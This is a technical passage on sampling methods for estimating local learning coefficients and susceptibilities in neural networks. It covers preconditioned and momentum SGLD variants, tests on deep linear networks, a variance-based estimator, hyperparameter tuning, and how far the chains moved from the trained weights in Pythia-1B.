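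Proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly, or something similar. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, show that deep linear networks violate this assumption, because the loss of a network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$ in the weights. They regard the success of SGLD near a checkpoint as an unexplained empirical fact, and think the explanation will depend on which region a chain visits in a finite run.

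### A separate step size for each weight

Timaeus's remedy of a separate step size for each weight, known as preconditioning, addresses this directly. Weight $i$ gets its own $\eta_i$:

$$w_{t+1,i} = w_{t,i} - \frac{\eta_i}{2}\Big[n\beta\, g_{t,i} + \gamma\,(w_{t,i} - w^*_i)\Big] + \sqrt{\eta_i}\;\xi_{t,i}.$$

The same $\eta_i$ scales the gradient, the pull and the noise, so for small fixed step sizes the chain still samples the same distribution. When each direction corresponds to a single weight, the best $\eta_i$ is inversely proportional to $A_i$. With $\eta_i = 0.2/A_i$, every direction in the example above relaxes in about 10 steps, with a variance 5% too large. Plain SGLD needed 100,000 steps for the same accuracy.

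Furman and Lau tested the idea in networks with ReLU neurons, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and output zero otherwise. Dividing one layer's weights and biases by $\alpha$ and multiplying the next layer's weights by $\alpha$ leaves the network's function unchanged, but raises the curvature by $\alpha^2$ in the first layer and lowers it by $\alpha^2$ in the second. Setting $\alpha = 100$ therefore multiplies the ratio of the two curvatures by $10^8$. When they set the step sizes by hand to compensate, the LLC estimate stayed the same as $\alpha$ varied over eight orders of magnitude.

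In a real network nobody knows the right step sizes in advance. RMSprop-SGLD estimates them from a running average of the squared gradients:

$$v_i \leftarrow b\,v_i + (1-b)\,g_i^2, \qquad \eta_i = \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{v_i} + a}.$$

The constant $b$ sets how slowly the average changes, and $a$ keeps the step finite where the gradient vanishes. The adaptive step size eases the problem but does not remove it. In a direction of curvature $\mu$, a settled chain has offsets of about $1/\sqrt{n\beta\mu}$ and therefore gradients of about $\sqrt{\mu/(n\beta)}$. The step size thus falls as $1/\sqrt{\mu}$, whereas the ideal one falls as $1/\mu$. If curvatures differ by a factor of 10,000, relaxation times still differ by a factor of 100.

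Separate step sizes also can't help when a steep and a flat direction involve the same weights. For the loss $(u+v)^2$, both weights always have the same gradient, so RMSprop gives them the same step size. The chain then moves equally fast along the steep direction $u = v$ and the flat direction $u = -v$, as it does in plain SGLD. Step sizes that depend on the chain's path also slightly change the distribution it samples from unless one adds a correction term, which is missing from Hitchcock and Hoogland's pseudocode.

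An Adam-style variant, named after the optimizer used to train Pythia, also replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones. This smooths out minibatch noise, but the chain then moves in a direction based partly on gradients from its earlier positions.

Momentum is another way to cross flat regions. Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC) gives each weight a velocity, which the gradient and the pull change slightly at every step. Friction slows the motion, and added random noise replaces the energy that friction removes. If friction removes 10% of the velocity per step, a constant force eventually produces ten times the velocity it adds in one step. The stochastic gradient Nosé-Hoover thermostat (SGNHT) also adjusts the friction during the run. When minibatch noise makes the weights move too fast, the friction rises until their average speed returns to its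 target.

One friction value cannot fully correct noise that differs from weight to weight. *Improving the stability of the covariance-controlled adaptive Langevin thermostat* (2025) works on a version for Gaussian gradient noise with an unknown covariance. But gradient noise in neural networks may not be Gaussian. Mensch and colleagues cite evidence that it has heavy tails, so very large errors are much more common than in a Gaussian distribution. In their method, every weight moves a fixed distance at each step and the gradient changes only the odds of moving up or down, so an unusual minibatch can't move a weight far. Their method stayed stable in regression problems where the error of SGLD exploded at larger step sizes, but they did not use it to estimate learning coefficients.

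Researchers can also combine preconditioning and momentum. *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (2026) describes a form of SGHMC that sets a mass for each weight from its squared gradients during warm-up. But such combinations can still be unstable. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026), a related sampler that works well on small models diverged on an image classifier with 428,000 parameters, despite preconditioning and a search over step sizes. Adapting the step size during the run and monitoring the variance of the energy fixed the problem.

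### Tests against known answers

None of this reasoning shows how accurate a sampler is on a real loss. Deep linear networks again provide the test, because a formula by the mathematician Miki Aoyagi gives exact values to compare against.

Furman and Lau tested LLC estimates on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. They generated networks with random depths and widths, reduced the rank of about half of the weight matrices, and estimated the LLC at a solution that fitted the data perfectly. The estimates stayed close to the values from Aoyagi's formula, even when the researchers first had to find the solution by training. In a further run on a small deep linear network, the estimate rose each time the network learned a map of higher rank. The formula is a weak reference, however, because a deep linear network has many perfect solutions with different LLCs and the formula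 gives only the lowest. An estimate above that value could have been correct.

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed this ambiguity by choosing solutions whose exact LLC they could calculate. Most of their tests use the most degenerate solutions, where Aoyagi's formula applies exactly, in four classes of network with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. The widest have layers of 3,000 units and the deepest have 40 layers. Newer mathematics also gives the exact LLC at less degenerate solutions, but the calculation quickly becomes infeasible, so those networks have at most about 10,000 parameters.

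They compared five samplers on 100 problems per class. Each run took 50,000 steps with minibatches of 500 examples, and they discarded the first 45,000 steps. Their main measure was the relative error $(\lambda - \hat\lambda)/\lambda$, which is positive when the estimate is too low. They also counted how often the estimates put two networks in the right order, since changes usually matter more than absolute values in studies of training.

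| Sampler | Large networks, most degenerate solutions | Networks up to about 10,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGLD | Many runs diverge at the step sizes that give accurate averages | Accurate at less degenerate solutions, too low at the most degenerate |
| RMSprop-SGLD | Accurate over a wide range of step sizes; fails abruptly above it | Too high at less degenerate solutions, with low variance |
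| Adam-style SGLD | Accurate over a wide range; fails gradually above it | Too high at less degenerate solutions, with low variance |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | Less accurate and more sensitive to step size than the two adaptive samplers | Best overall |

Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was about zero. This alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because two opposite errors can cancel at an intermediate step size. Small steps leave shallow directions unexplored and lower the estimate, while large steps widen the draws and raise it. Consistently accurate estimates across a wide range of step sizes are much less likely to be accidental, and the two adaptive samplers had the widest such range. In the larger classes, they also ordered the networks correctly over a wider range, starting at step sizes too small for accurate estimates.

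Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSprop-SGLD over the Adam-style variant because its failures are easier to detect without knowing the true LLC. Above a certain step size, its loss shows large spikes and its estimates exceed half the number of parameters, the upper bound on the LLC, by orders of magnitude. With the Adam-style sampler, the estimates drift from the true value while the loss curves still look reasonable.

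The ranking depends on network size. The adaptive samplers' lead was unclear at 100,000 parameters, clear at 10 million, and narrower at 100 million. No one knows why these samplers overestimate the LLC at less degenerate solutions, or whether they do so in large networks. This matters for developmental studies because if a network becomes less degenerate during training, its true LLC rises, and a sampler with this bias would exaggerate the rise.

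### From deep linear networks to transformers

To see whether the ranking holds outside deep linear networks, Hitchcock and Hoogland trained a four-layer transformer without MLP blocks on text from the Pile. They tracked the LLC estimate of a single attention head over training, at four step sizes between $10^{-4}$ and $3 \times 10^{-3}$. RMSprop-SGLD gave similar curves over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, and its loss had fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, RMSprop-SGLD returned invalid numbers, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values. These results support using RMSprop-SGLD, as *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) does. But the experiment tests consistency, so it can't show that the estimates are accurate.

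Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy that other models can have. Their learning coefficient is always half the number of directions that lead away from the set of perfect solutions. In other models, half that number is only an upper bound. For example, the loss $x^4$ has one such direction, so the bound is $1/2$, but its learning coefficient is $1/4$. A sampler could therefore pass the benchmark and still handle directions like this one badly. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) could help fill this gap, because its algorithm finds the exact local learning coefficient for any polynomial in two variables. Those models are tiny, but they include kinds of degeneracy that the benchmark leaves out.

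The test conditions were also easier than those of a real study. The benchmark chains start at a perfect solution, while a language model's checkpoint is rarely at even a local minimum. The benchmark chains also run for 50,000 steps, about 300 times as many as the chains for single heads in Pythia-1B. Good results on deep linear networks show that the estimator and the code can work in 100 million dimensions given enough steps, but not that a few hundred steps are enough in a transformer.

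### Estimating the coefficient from loss fluctuations

The usual estimate uses the checkpoint's loss as its baseline. This loss has to be accurate because $n\beta$ multiplies any error in it. At $n\beta = 10^4$, an error of 0.001 shifts the estimate by 10. Away from a minimum, it is also unclear which loss to use as the baseline.

Cai avoids the baseline by measuring how much the loss fluctuates. The method starts from an estimator that Toru Imai proposed in 2019. With $t = n\beta$, the total weight $Z(t)$ of the neighbourhood falls as $t^{-\lambda}$, and its first derivative gave the average excess loss, $\lambda/t$. The second derivative gives the variance:

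$$\operatorname{Var}[L_n(w)] = \frac{d^2}{dt^2}\log Z(t) = \frac{\lambda}{t^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = t^2\operatorname{Var}[L_n(w)].$$

Adding a constant to every loss does not change the variance, so the estimate needs no baseline.

Imai's version assumes that one can compute the loss on the full dataset. With minibatches, the measured loss varies between draws because both the weights and the data change. The variation from the data tends to cancel in an average, but it adds to a variance, and here that variance is multiplied by $t^2$. In one of Cai's examples, $t = 10^4$, a single loss measurement has a standard deviation of 0.002, and each draw gets 64 measurements. The noise contributes $10^8 \times 0.002^2/64 = 6.25$ to an estimate that should be near 0.5.

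Cai's correction is to measure the noise separately. At each draw $m$, the program evaluates the loss on $N$ fresh minibatches without moving the weights. Any variation among these values must come from the data. If $\bar L_m$ is their mean and $s_m^2$ their sample variance, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\lambda_{\mathrm{var}} = t^2\left(S^2(\bar L) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{s_m^2}{N}\right),$$

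where $S^2(\bar L)$ is the sample variance of the means over the $M$ draws. Cai proves that the subtraction removes the noise on average, whether or not the chain has settled, as long as the evaluation minibatches are independent of those that drive the chain.

For the loss $u^2$, the variance-based estimate was 6.83 without the correction and 0.576 with it, against a predicted 0.554. The prediction is above 0.5 because the correction does not remove the error from the finite step, which affects the variance more than the mean: a direction whose draws have 5% too much variance contributes about 10% too much. The factor by which the pull reduces a direction's contribution to the usual estimate is also squared in the variance-based one. A direction with $n\beta\mu = \gamma$ contributes 0.25 to the usual estimate and 0.125 to the variance-based one, so the two can differ even when both chains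 sample perfectly.

Cai then trained five small image classifiers on handwritten digits and applied the method throughout training. From epoch 40 to epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected one rose from 180 to 228. At epoch 40, noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected value. The late rise in the corrected estimate appeared in all five networks, and in 19 of 20 combinations of network and localization strength.

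This may not be a rise in the LLC, though, because a sloping loss also fluctuates as the weights move. When Cai subtracted the linear part of the loss, the rise was no longer consistent.

Minibatch noise can also affect susceptibilities and BIFs, which are both covariances. If the two quantities in the covariance are computed on the same random minibatch, their shared noise adds to the covariance. Using independent minibatches for the two, or one fixed set of examples for every draw, avoids this without a correction.

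The variance-based estimate takes a lot of compute for language models. For the classifiers, Cai used 32,768 examples for evaluation at every step (512 minibatches of 64), compared with 1,024 for the gradient. With sequences as long as Pythia's, this would be 67 million tokens per step. The program could reduce this by evaluating only the draws it keeps, and fewer minibatches might be enough, but Cai has tested the method only on toy losses and one type of digit classifier.

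## Setting temperature, localization and step size

An LLC estimate depends on six settings. The inverse temperature $n\beta$ and the localization strength $\gamma$ define the target distribution, so they change the estimate even when the sampling is perfect. The step size, batch size, chain length and burn-in affect only how closely the draws follow that distribution.

### Which directions the estimate counts

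For a quadratic loss with curvatures $\mu_i$, perfect sampling gives the estimate

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_i \frac{n\beta\mu_i}{n\beta\mu_i + \gamma}.$$

For example, a model with three weights and curvatures 10, 0.1 and 0.001 is regular because all three curvatures are positive, so its true LLC is 1.5. The table shows what each direction contributes at three settings.

| Setting | $\mu = 10$ | $\mu = 0.1$ | $\mu = 0.001$ | Estimate |
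|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n\beta = 10$, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.495 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0.75 |
| $n\beta = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 1.245 |
| $n\beta = 10$, $\gamma = 100$ | 0.250 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.255 |

At any finite setting of $\gamma$ and $n\beta$, whether the estimate counts a direction depends on how its curvature compares with the ratio $\gamma/(n\beta)$, which acts as a soft cutoff. The cutoffs in the three rows are 0.1, 0.001 and 10.

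With $\gamma = 1$, the estimate doesn't reach 1.495 until $n\beta$ reaches 100,000. A real network may have no natural place for the cutoff. If it has 1,000 directions for every factor of ten in curvature, each tenfold increase in $n\beta$ adds 500 to the estimate until the cutoff passes the shallowest direction.

Multiplying $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ by the same number leaves the formula unchanged but narrows the distribution, because the draws along a flat direction have standard deviation $1/\sqrt\gamma$. This narrowing changes the estimate when the loss isn't quadratic. A direction in which the loss rises as $x^4$ should contribute 0.25, but it contributes 0.22 at $n\beta = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 10$, 0.18 when both are ten times larger, and 0.10 when both are a hundred times larger. If the sampler is working well and the estimate changes when both settings are multiplied by the same number,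 the loss near the checkpoint is not simply quadratic.

The same two settings also affect influence functions. Kreer and colleagues show that, to leading order, the BIF multiplies the slopes of the two losses in each direction and divides by $n\beta\mu + \gamma$, so $\gamma$ acts as the damping constant that older methods add to the curvature. The settings may also affect the sign of an influence. For a picture of a lemon, their BIFs and an older method called EK-FAC gave opposite answers on whether training pictures of oranges helped or hurt. They suspect that both answers are right, because pictures of any fruit help the classifier recognise fruit at a coarse scale, while at a finer scale it has to tell oranges from lemons. They left testing this, by repeating the measurement at several settings, to future work.

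### The temperature that theory recommends

Watanabe's theory suggests $\beta = 1/\log n$, so $n\beta = n/\log n$. In Hitchcock and Hoogland's restatement of the underlying theorem, the average estimate approaches the true LLC as $n$ grows if $\beta = \beta_0/\log n$ for any positive constant $\beta_0$. In that limit $n\beta$ grows without bound, so with $\gamma$ fixed the cutoff falls to zero and every curved direction eventually counts. The theorem also assumes that the draws stay inside a bounded region, but the Gaussian pull only makes distant draws unlikely. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that their use of it departs from the theory.

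In the early version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues gave $\beta = 1/\log n$ for their 3-million-parameter transformer. Later work on larger models treats $n\beta$ as one free setting because only the product appears in the localized posterior, the SGLD step and the estimator. The theorem also describes a limit and leaves $\beta_0$ open, so it doesn't determine a value of $\beta$ for a particular dataset. Kreer and colleagues add that a network trained by many small updates may not use its data as Bayesian inference would, so the size of the training set is not obviously the right $n$.

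For a language model, it is unclear whether $n$ should count sequences or tokens. Pythia was trained on about 146 million sequences, or 300 billion tokens, so $n/\log n$ is 7.8 million if $n$ counts sequences and 11 billion if it counts tokens.

Even the smaller value would be impractical. Minibatch noise raises the variance of each step by a fraction $\eta(n\beta)^2s^2/4$. With $s = 0.1$ and $n\beta$ at 7.8 million, keeping that fraction at 2.5% requires a step size of about $1.6 \times 10^{-13}$, and with $\gamma = 100$ a flat direction would then need more than 100 billion steps to relax. Lowering $n\beta$ suppresses this noise far more effectively than enlarging the batch, because the fraction scales with the square of $n\beta$ but only inversely with batch size.

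*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used a much smaller value to measure susceptibilities in a 9-billion-parameter reward model built on Google's open model Gemma 2. The training set had 74,508 pairs of answers, for which $n/\log n$ is about 6,600. They set $n\beta$ to 300, which corresponds to $\beta_0 \approx 0.045$.

A low $n\beta$ also has a drawback, which is that the sampled models can be much worse than the checkpoint. By the definition of the estimator, their average loss is higher than the checkpoint's by $\hat\lambda/(n\beta)$. An estimate of 60 at $n\beta = 30$ would mean an average loss 2 higher, which is too large a gap to call the sampled models "almost as good" as the trained one.

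### Published settings

The last row of this table comes from the Gemma study and the others from Kreer and colleagues.

| Model | Sampler | $n\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Step size | Chains × draws | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 image classifier, 2 million parameters | SGLD | 200 | 10,000 | $10^{-5}$ | 4 × 100 | 1,024 |
| Inception-v1 image classifier | SGLD | 10 | 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ | 15 × 1,000 | 256 |
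| Pythia-14M, fine-tuned | SGLD | 800 | 50,000 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 4 × 300 | 128 |
| Pythia models of several sizes | SGLD | 30 | 300 | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 4 × 500 | 32 |
| Pythia-2.8B | SGLD | 2,000 | 7,000 | $8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 5 × 1,000 | 64 |
| Gemma 2 9B reward model | RMSprop-SGLD | 300 | 50,000 | $10^{-7}$ | 4 × 100, 30 steps apart | 16 |

The settings show no trend with model size. The runs on the smallest Pythia model and the 9-billion-parameter model used the same $\gamma$, and the two settings for large Pythia models differ by a factor of 67 in $n\beta$. All of these runs estimated influence functions or susceptibilities, so none of the settings has been shown to give accurate LLCs at these sizes.

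Copying a row to another study is also risky because the units can differ. Kreer and colleagues define the loss on a sequence as the sum over its tokens. If their sampler followed that definition, $n\beta = 30$ on sequences of 150 tokens would correspond to about 4,500 for a loss averaged over tokens. They also varied which weights they sampled, using only the attention weights in Pythia-14M and Pythia-2.8B but adding the MLP weights when they compared model sizes.

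The step sizes are also hard to compare. Kreer and colleagues found that preconditioned samplers such as RMSprop-SGLD gave better results over a wider range of settings, but their table does not list which variant each run used. In the Gemma run, RMSprop-SGLD divides the nominal step size by $\sqrt{v_i} + a$, with $a = 0.1$. If a gradient of length 10 is spread evenly over 9 billion weights, each weight's gradient is about 0.0001, far smaller than $a$. Nearly every weight would have the same step size, about $10^{-6}$, and the preconditioning would reduce it only for the few weights with unusually large gradients.

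The published numbers allow a rough check on chain length. A flat direction needs about $2/(\eta\gamma)$ steps to relax. If the sampler was plain SGLD, that is 20 steps for ResNet-9 and Pythia-14M, about 360 for Pythia-2.8B, and about 1,300 for the runs across Pythia sizes. The chains in the runs across Pythia sizes had only 500 steps and no burn-in. Even a direction with $n\beta\mu = \gamma$, which should contribute 0.25 to an LLC estimate, would contribute only 0.12 on average over such a chain. Kreer and colleagues call these settings fairly conservative because larger models gave interpretable results with even fewer draws. But results can be interpretable well before a chain has settled, while an LLC estimate from the same chain would be too low.

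### Reading a loss trace

The main diagnostic is the loss trace, a plot of $n\beta\,(L_n(w_t) - L_n(w^*))$ at each step $t$. The LLC estimate is the average value of the trace after burn-in.

For the three-weight model at $n\beta = 1{,}000$ and $\gamma = 1$, a perfect sampler would give 1.245. The next table lists the expected trace height for plain SGLD with exact gradients, starting from the checkpoint.

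| Step size | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps | After 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.97 | 1.10 | 1.27 |
| $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1.58 | 1.74 | 1.75 |
| $4.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | diverged | diverged | diverged |

Divergence is the easiest problem to see. The largest step size is only slightly above the stability limit of $4.0 \times 10^{-4}$, yet the expected height passes 350,000 within 100 steps. In a neural network, the trace may rise sharply, show tall spikes, or end in invalid numbers. Another sign of divergence is an estimate above the upper bound, which is half the number of sampled weights.

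A chain that hasn't equilibrated is harder to recognise. With the smallest step size, the trace rises by only 0.017 between steps 2,000 and 3,000, while individual draws scatter by about 1. The trace looks flat at about 1.04 but still has to rise by 0.23, because the chain has barely begun to spread along the shallowest direction. Running several chains does not reveal this, since they all start at the checkpoint and rise together. A better test is to run the chain several times longer and see whether the estimate rises.

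A trace can also level off at the wrong value. With the middle step size, it settles at 1.75, above even the true LLC, because the sampler overshoots in the steepest direction and doubles the variance there. The trace passes 1.51 at step 200, so stopping there would give almost exactly the right answer by accident. Only comparing results across step sizes reveals this error.

A negative estimate means the draws have a lower average loss than the checkpoint. If the baseline loss is 2.500, the draws average 2.498 and $n\beta$ is 2,000, the estimate is $-4$. At step 0 the weights are still those of the checkpoint, so a trace that averages below zero at that step suggests the baseline was computed on different data. If the trace starts at zero and then falls, the chain has probably moved to nearby weights with lower loss, which can happen when the checkpoint is not a minimum.

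### A tuning procedure

No published rule gives the right settings for a new model, so researchers have to search for them. The following procedure limits most of the search to a few checkpoints.

1. Choose three or four checkpoints from different parts of training, including an early one and the last. Fix the dataset, the definition of the loss and the weights to sample, because changing any of these changes the meaning of $n\beta$ and $\gamma$.
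2. Try values of $n\beta$ and $\gamma$ about a factor of three apart. Discard combinations whose draws are much worse than the checkpoint.
3. For each remaining combination, run short chains at increasing step sizes until the trace spikes or diverges. Save the whole trace. The burn-in then needs no runs of its own, because one can choose it afterwards by discarding the part where the trace is still climbing.
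4. Look for a plateau: a range of step sizes, ideally a factor of ten or more, over which the settled traces have the same height. Take a step size from inside the plateau, then double the chain length and the batch size in turn. The estimate should move by no more than the chains differ from one another.
5. Fix all the settings and run every checkpoint with them. Inspect the traces again, since a step size that was stable at the test checkpoints may diverge at a steeper one.

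The plateau in step 4 is with respect to step size. A plateau in $n\beta$ would also be useful, but it may not exist, as the example with evenly spread curvatures shows.

The hyperparameter search can be long. Four values of $n\beta$, three of $\gamma$ and four step sizes at three checkpoints make 144 combinations, before counting repeated chains. On a model with billions of parameters, a researcher might first narrow the range on a single attention head, though a step size that works for one head may be too large for the whole network.

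Kreer and colleagues provide some evidence about how reliable a sweep is. They evaluated their influence estimates by retraining a model on 100 random subsets of the data and correlating the predicted losses with the actual ones. For ResNet-9, with a burn-in of 100 steps, the correlation was stable for $n\beta$ from 100 to 3,000 and $\gamma$ from 1,000 to 100,000, as long as the loss trace converged.

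On a language model, the settings mattered much more. After a wide search on the fine-tuned Pythia-14M, the best score was 0.110, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for a method that compares gradients. The scores are noisy, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.13, and the best score from a search tends to overstate how well the chosen settings work. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to poor understanding of how temperature, localization and step size interact in language models. LLC estimates have no such retraining score to tune against, so a researcher can only check the traces and the stability of the result.

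### One setting for a whole run or two model sizes

Using the same settings at every checkpoint prevents researchers from mistaking a change in settings for a change in the model. If a researcher retuned between two checkpoints and moved from the first row of the three-weight table to the second, the estimate would rise from 0.75 to 1.245 even if the model had not changed.

But even with fixed settings, the estimate can change when the LLC does not. Suppose that training makes all three curvatures ten times larger. At $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 1$, the estimate rises from 0.75 to 1.00 because the loss is steeper and more of its curvature lies above the cutoff, although the true LLC is still 1.5. An LLC curve measured at one setting therefore mixes changes in degeneracy with changes in steepness. Repeating the whole curve with a different cutoff helps, because a bend at the same training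 step in both curves is unlikely to come from a single group of directions crossing the cutoff. A sudden change in steepness across the whole network could still produce such a bend.

Using the same settings for models of different sizes is harder to justify. Suppose the LLC estimate is 60 in a small model and 6,000 in a large one. At $n\beta = 300$, the draws would have an average excess loss of 0.2 in the small model and 20 in the large one. A model that assigns equal probability to all 50,304 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary has a loss of only 10.8, so the large model's draws would on average be worse than uniform guessing. The large model would need a higher $n\beta$ or stronger localization. Kreer and colleagues used one setting for all the Pythia sizes they compared, but they were comparing running times, for which equal settings are appropriate.

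### Why orderings may survive

The estimates' absolute values depend on the cutoff, but their order can hold at every setting. In the quadratic formula, each direction's contribution grows with its curvature. Suppose two attention heads' curvatures are each sorted from steepest to shallowest. If the first head's curvature is at least as large as the second's at every position, its estimate is at least as high for any $n\beta$ and $\gamma$. Heads in one layer also have the same number of weights and use the same sampler, so their estimates may share much of its bias. This could explain why Wang and colleagues, in their earlier study of attention heads, trusted the order of their estimates more than the values. The adaptive samplers' correct rankings of deep linear networks at small step sizes also suggest that the order is more reliable.

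The estimates can rank two components in the wrong order when their curvatures are distributed differently. Suppose component A has two directions with curvature 10 and one flat direction, and component B has three directions with curvature 0.01. Their true LLCs are 1.0 and 1.5. With $\gamma = 1$ and $n\beta = 10$, the estimates are 0.99 for A and 0.14 for B. The order becomes correct once $n\beta$ exceeds about 200. An attention head and an MLP block could differ in this way, so a researcher comparing them should check the order at several cutoffs.

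Some analyses avoid relying on absolute magnitudes. Kreer and colleagues often divide a BIF by the product of the two losses' standard deviations, which turns the covariance into a correlation between $-1$ and 1. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M, and rescaled each attention head's values to mean 0 and variance 1 before looking for groups of similar tokens. If a different temperature only doubled all of one head's susceptibilities, the rescaled values would be the same. Rescaling can't correct for a setting that changes which tokens a head responds to most.

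## Checking that samples stay near the trained weights

The localized posterior is useful only if its samples still resemble the checkpoint. If the pull toward the checkpoint is too weak, a sampler can converge and still produce networks that no longer behave like the trained one.

### How far the pull lets the weights move

Where the loss is flat, only the pull toward the trained weights limits how far the samples spread, and their standard deviation is $1/\sqrt\gamma$. With $\gamma = 100$, that is 0.1. A typical weight in a language model is around 0.02, so sampling can move it by five times its own size.

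A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If every weight has a random offset five times its size, the random part of that sum is typically about five times the trained part, unless the trained weights line up closely with the input. Some changes to the weights are harmless at any size, such as scaling up one layer's weights and scaling down the next layer's to compensate. But random offsets rarely combine in this way, and in many directions where the loss looks flat at the checkpoint, it rises farther out.

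The total displacement also grows with model size. If each of $d$ weights moves by 0.1, the whole weight vector moves by $0.1\sqrt d$, which is about 173 for 3 million weights and 3,162 for a billion. Keeping the larger model's draws within a distance of 173 would take a $\gamma$ of about 33,000. A $\gamma$ tuned on a small model therefore allows a far larger region of weight space in a big one. This doesn't by itself make the larger model's draws worse, because the displacement is five times the size of the weights in both models.

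Short chains end before the samples spread as far as the pull allows. Without a pull or a gradient, noise gives each weight a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\eta s}$ after $s$ steps. Published values of $\gamma$ vary widely. For small transformers, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used 0.01, while *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) lists 200 and 300 for its language models. The next table compares these models with the larger ones, assuming a flat direction and plain SGLD.

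| Measurement | $\gamma$ | Limit set by the pull | Spread at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformers, linear regression | 0.01 | 10 | 0.45 |
| Small language models | 200–300 | 0.06–0.07 | about 0.07 |
| Pythia-1B, one attention head (Ji and colleagues) | 0.012 | 9.1 | 0.063 |
| Pythia models of several sizes (Kreer and colleagues) | 300 | 0.058 | 0.042 |
| Pythia-2.8B (Kreer and colleagues) | 7,000 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
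| Gemma 2 9B reward model | 50,000 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |

The pull toward the trained weights has practically no effect in the first row, as in the Pythia-1B runs, so doubling the number of steps would widen the region sampled.

### Where the chains went in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues measured these displacements directly when studying how Pythia-1B matches brackets. The model reads a string of nested brackets and must predict the closing bracket that fits the most recent unclosed one. The main batch has 128 strings with four kinds of bracket, and 5,475 places where the next token is a closing bracket. The last checkpoint predicts the correct bracket in 59.5% of those places. Of its errors, 77% are opening brackets, which are usually legal continuations too.

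The team assigned 26 of the model's 144 components to a circuit for this task by switching components off and replacing parts of their outputs. Some of these components track which brackets are open. Removing the directions that carry this record lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. This gave the team a mechanism, found without using geometry, to compare with geometric measurements at all 154 checkpoints.

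In one set of measurements, the team used ordinary SGLD to sample each component, each of the 16 layers and the full model at every checkpoint on two versions of the task, for a total of 49,588 estimates. The chains were short, with 160 steps for a single component, and most had not settled. The loss was still rising during the last 60 steps in 90.5% of the 20,654 single-component measurements with saved traces on the four-bracket task.

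To see where the chains had gone, the team reran 24 cases (five components and the full model, at four checkpoints) with two chains each. They compared the original settings, a very strong pull, and the settings of DevInterp, a Python package for sampling and LLC estimation (described in *A library for doing research on developmental interpretability*). The table gives the median displacement relative to the root-mean-square size of the weights, and the median Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predictions moved from the checkpoint's. For example, if a model's probabilities for two tokens shift from 60–40 to 50–50, the KL divergence is 0.02 nats.

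| Settings | Displacement | KL divergence (nats) | Loss of the full model at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sampling | 0 | 0 | 1.38 |
| Original sweep | 4.76 | 3.28 | 10.56 |
| $\gamma = 100$, $n\beta = 636$, $\eta = 10^{-5}$ | 2.96 | 1.56 | 0.81 |
| $\gamma = 100$, $n\beta = 636$, $\eta = 10^{-4}$ | 6.88 | 3.20 | 3.42 |
| $\gamma = 10^6$, $\eta = 10^{-7}$ | 0.08 | 0.00016 | 1.41 |

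With the original settings, the sampled full model did about as badly as uniform guessing, which has a loss of 10.8. The team repeated the run with the same random numbers but without the loss gradient. The loss was 11.59, about 1 nat higher than with the gradient, so noise caused most of the increase in loss from the trained model. Each step's gradient term was about 100,000 times smaller than its noise term, but the gradient still had a measurable effect, probably because its pushes accumulate while random moves largely cancel.

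Noise also explains the displacements at $\gamma = 100$. For a flat direction, the SGLD formula predicts that the larger step size moves the weights 2.33 times as far as the smaller one after 160 steps, and the measured ratio is 2.32. Raising $n\beta$ to 1,700 did not change the displacements, but it moved the sampled models' predictions farther from the checkpoint's.

The third row shows a problem that a check for rising loss would miss. At 0.81, the sampled model's loss on the bracket task was lower than the checkpoint's, but its predictions had changed a great deal. Pythia was trained to continue ordinary text, so the checkpoint is not a minimum of the bracket loss. SGLD therefore fine-tuned the model on the batch while noise scattered its weights. At this step size, the LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, with a median of $-172$.

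A stronger pull keeps the weights in place but removes the influence of the loss. The chains need a $\gamma$ of about 700,000 to hold the displacement at 5% of the typical weight size. At $n\beta = 636$, the cutoff $\gamma/(n\beta)$ is about 1,100, so the loss hardly affects the draws in directions with much less curvature than that. Ji and colleagues conclude that such a chain samples only the prior, which is the bell curve the pull alone would produce.

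The average loss over these draws still contains some information, because random displacements raise the loss more when the surrounding surface is steeper. But a random number generator could produce the same draws without running a chain. Raising $n\beta$ in proportion to $\gamma$, to about 4.5 million, would restore the influence of the loss, but minibatch noise would then force SGLD to take impractically small steps.

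### An explicit limit on displacement

Since tuning the chain did not solve the problem, the team set limits on the draws themselves. A draw lies inside the allowed region if it meets four conditions:

- The KL divergence from the checkpoint's predictions is at most 0.02 nats.
- The loss changes by at most 0.1 nats.
- Accuracy changes by at most 2 percentage points.
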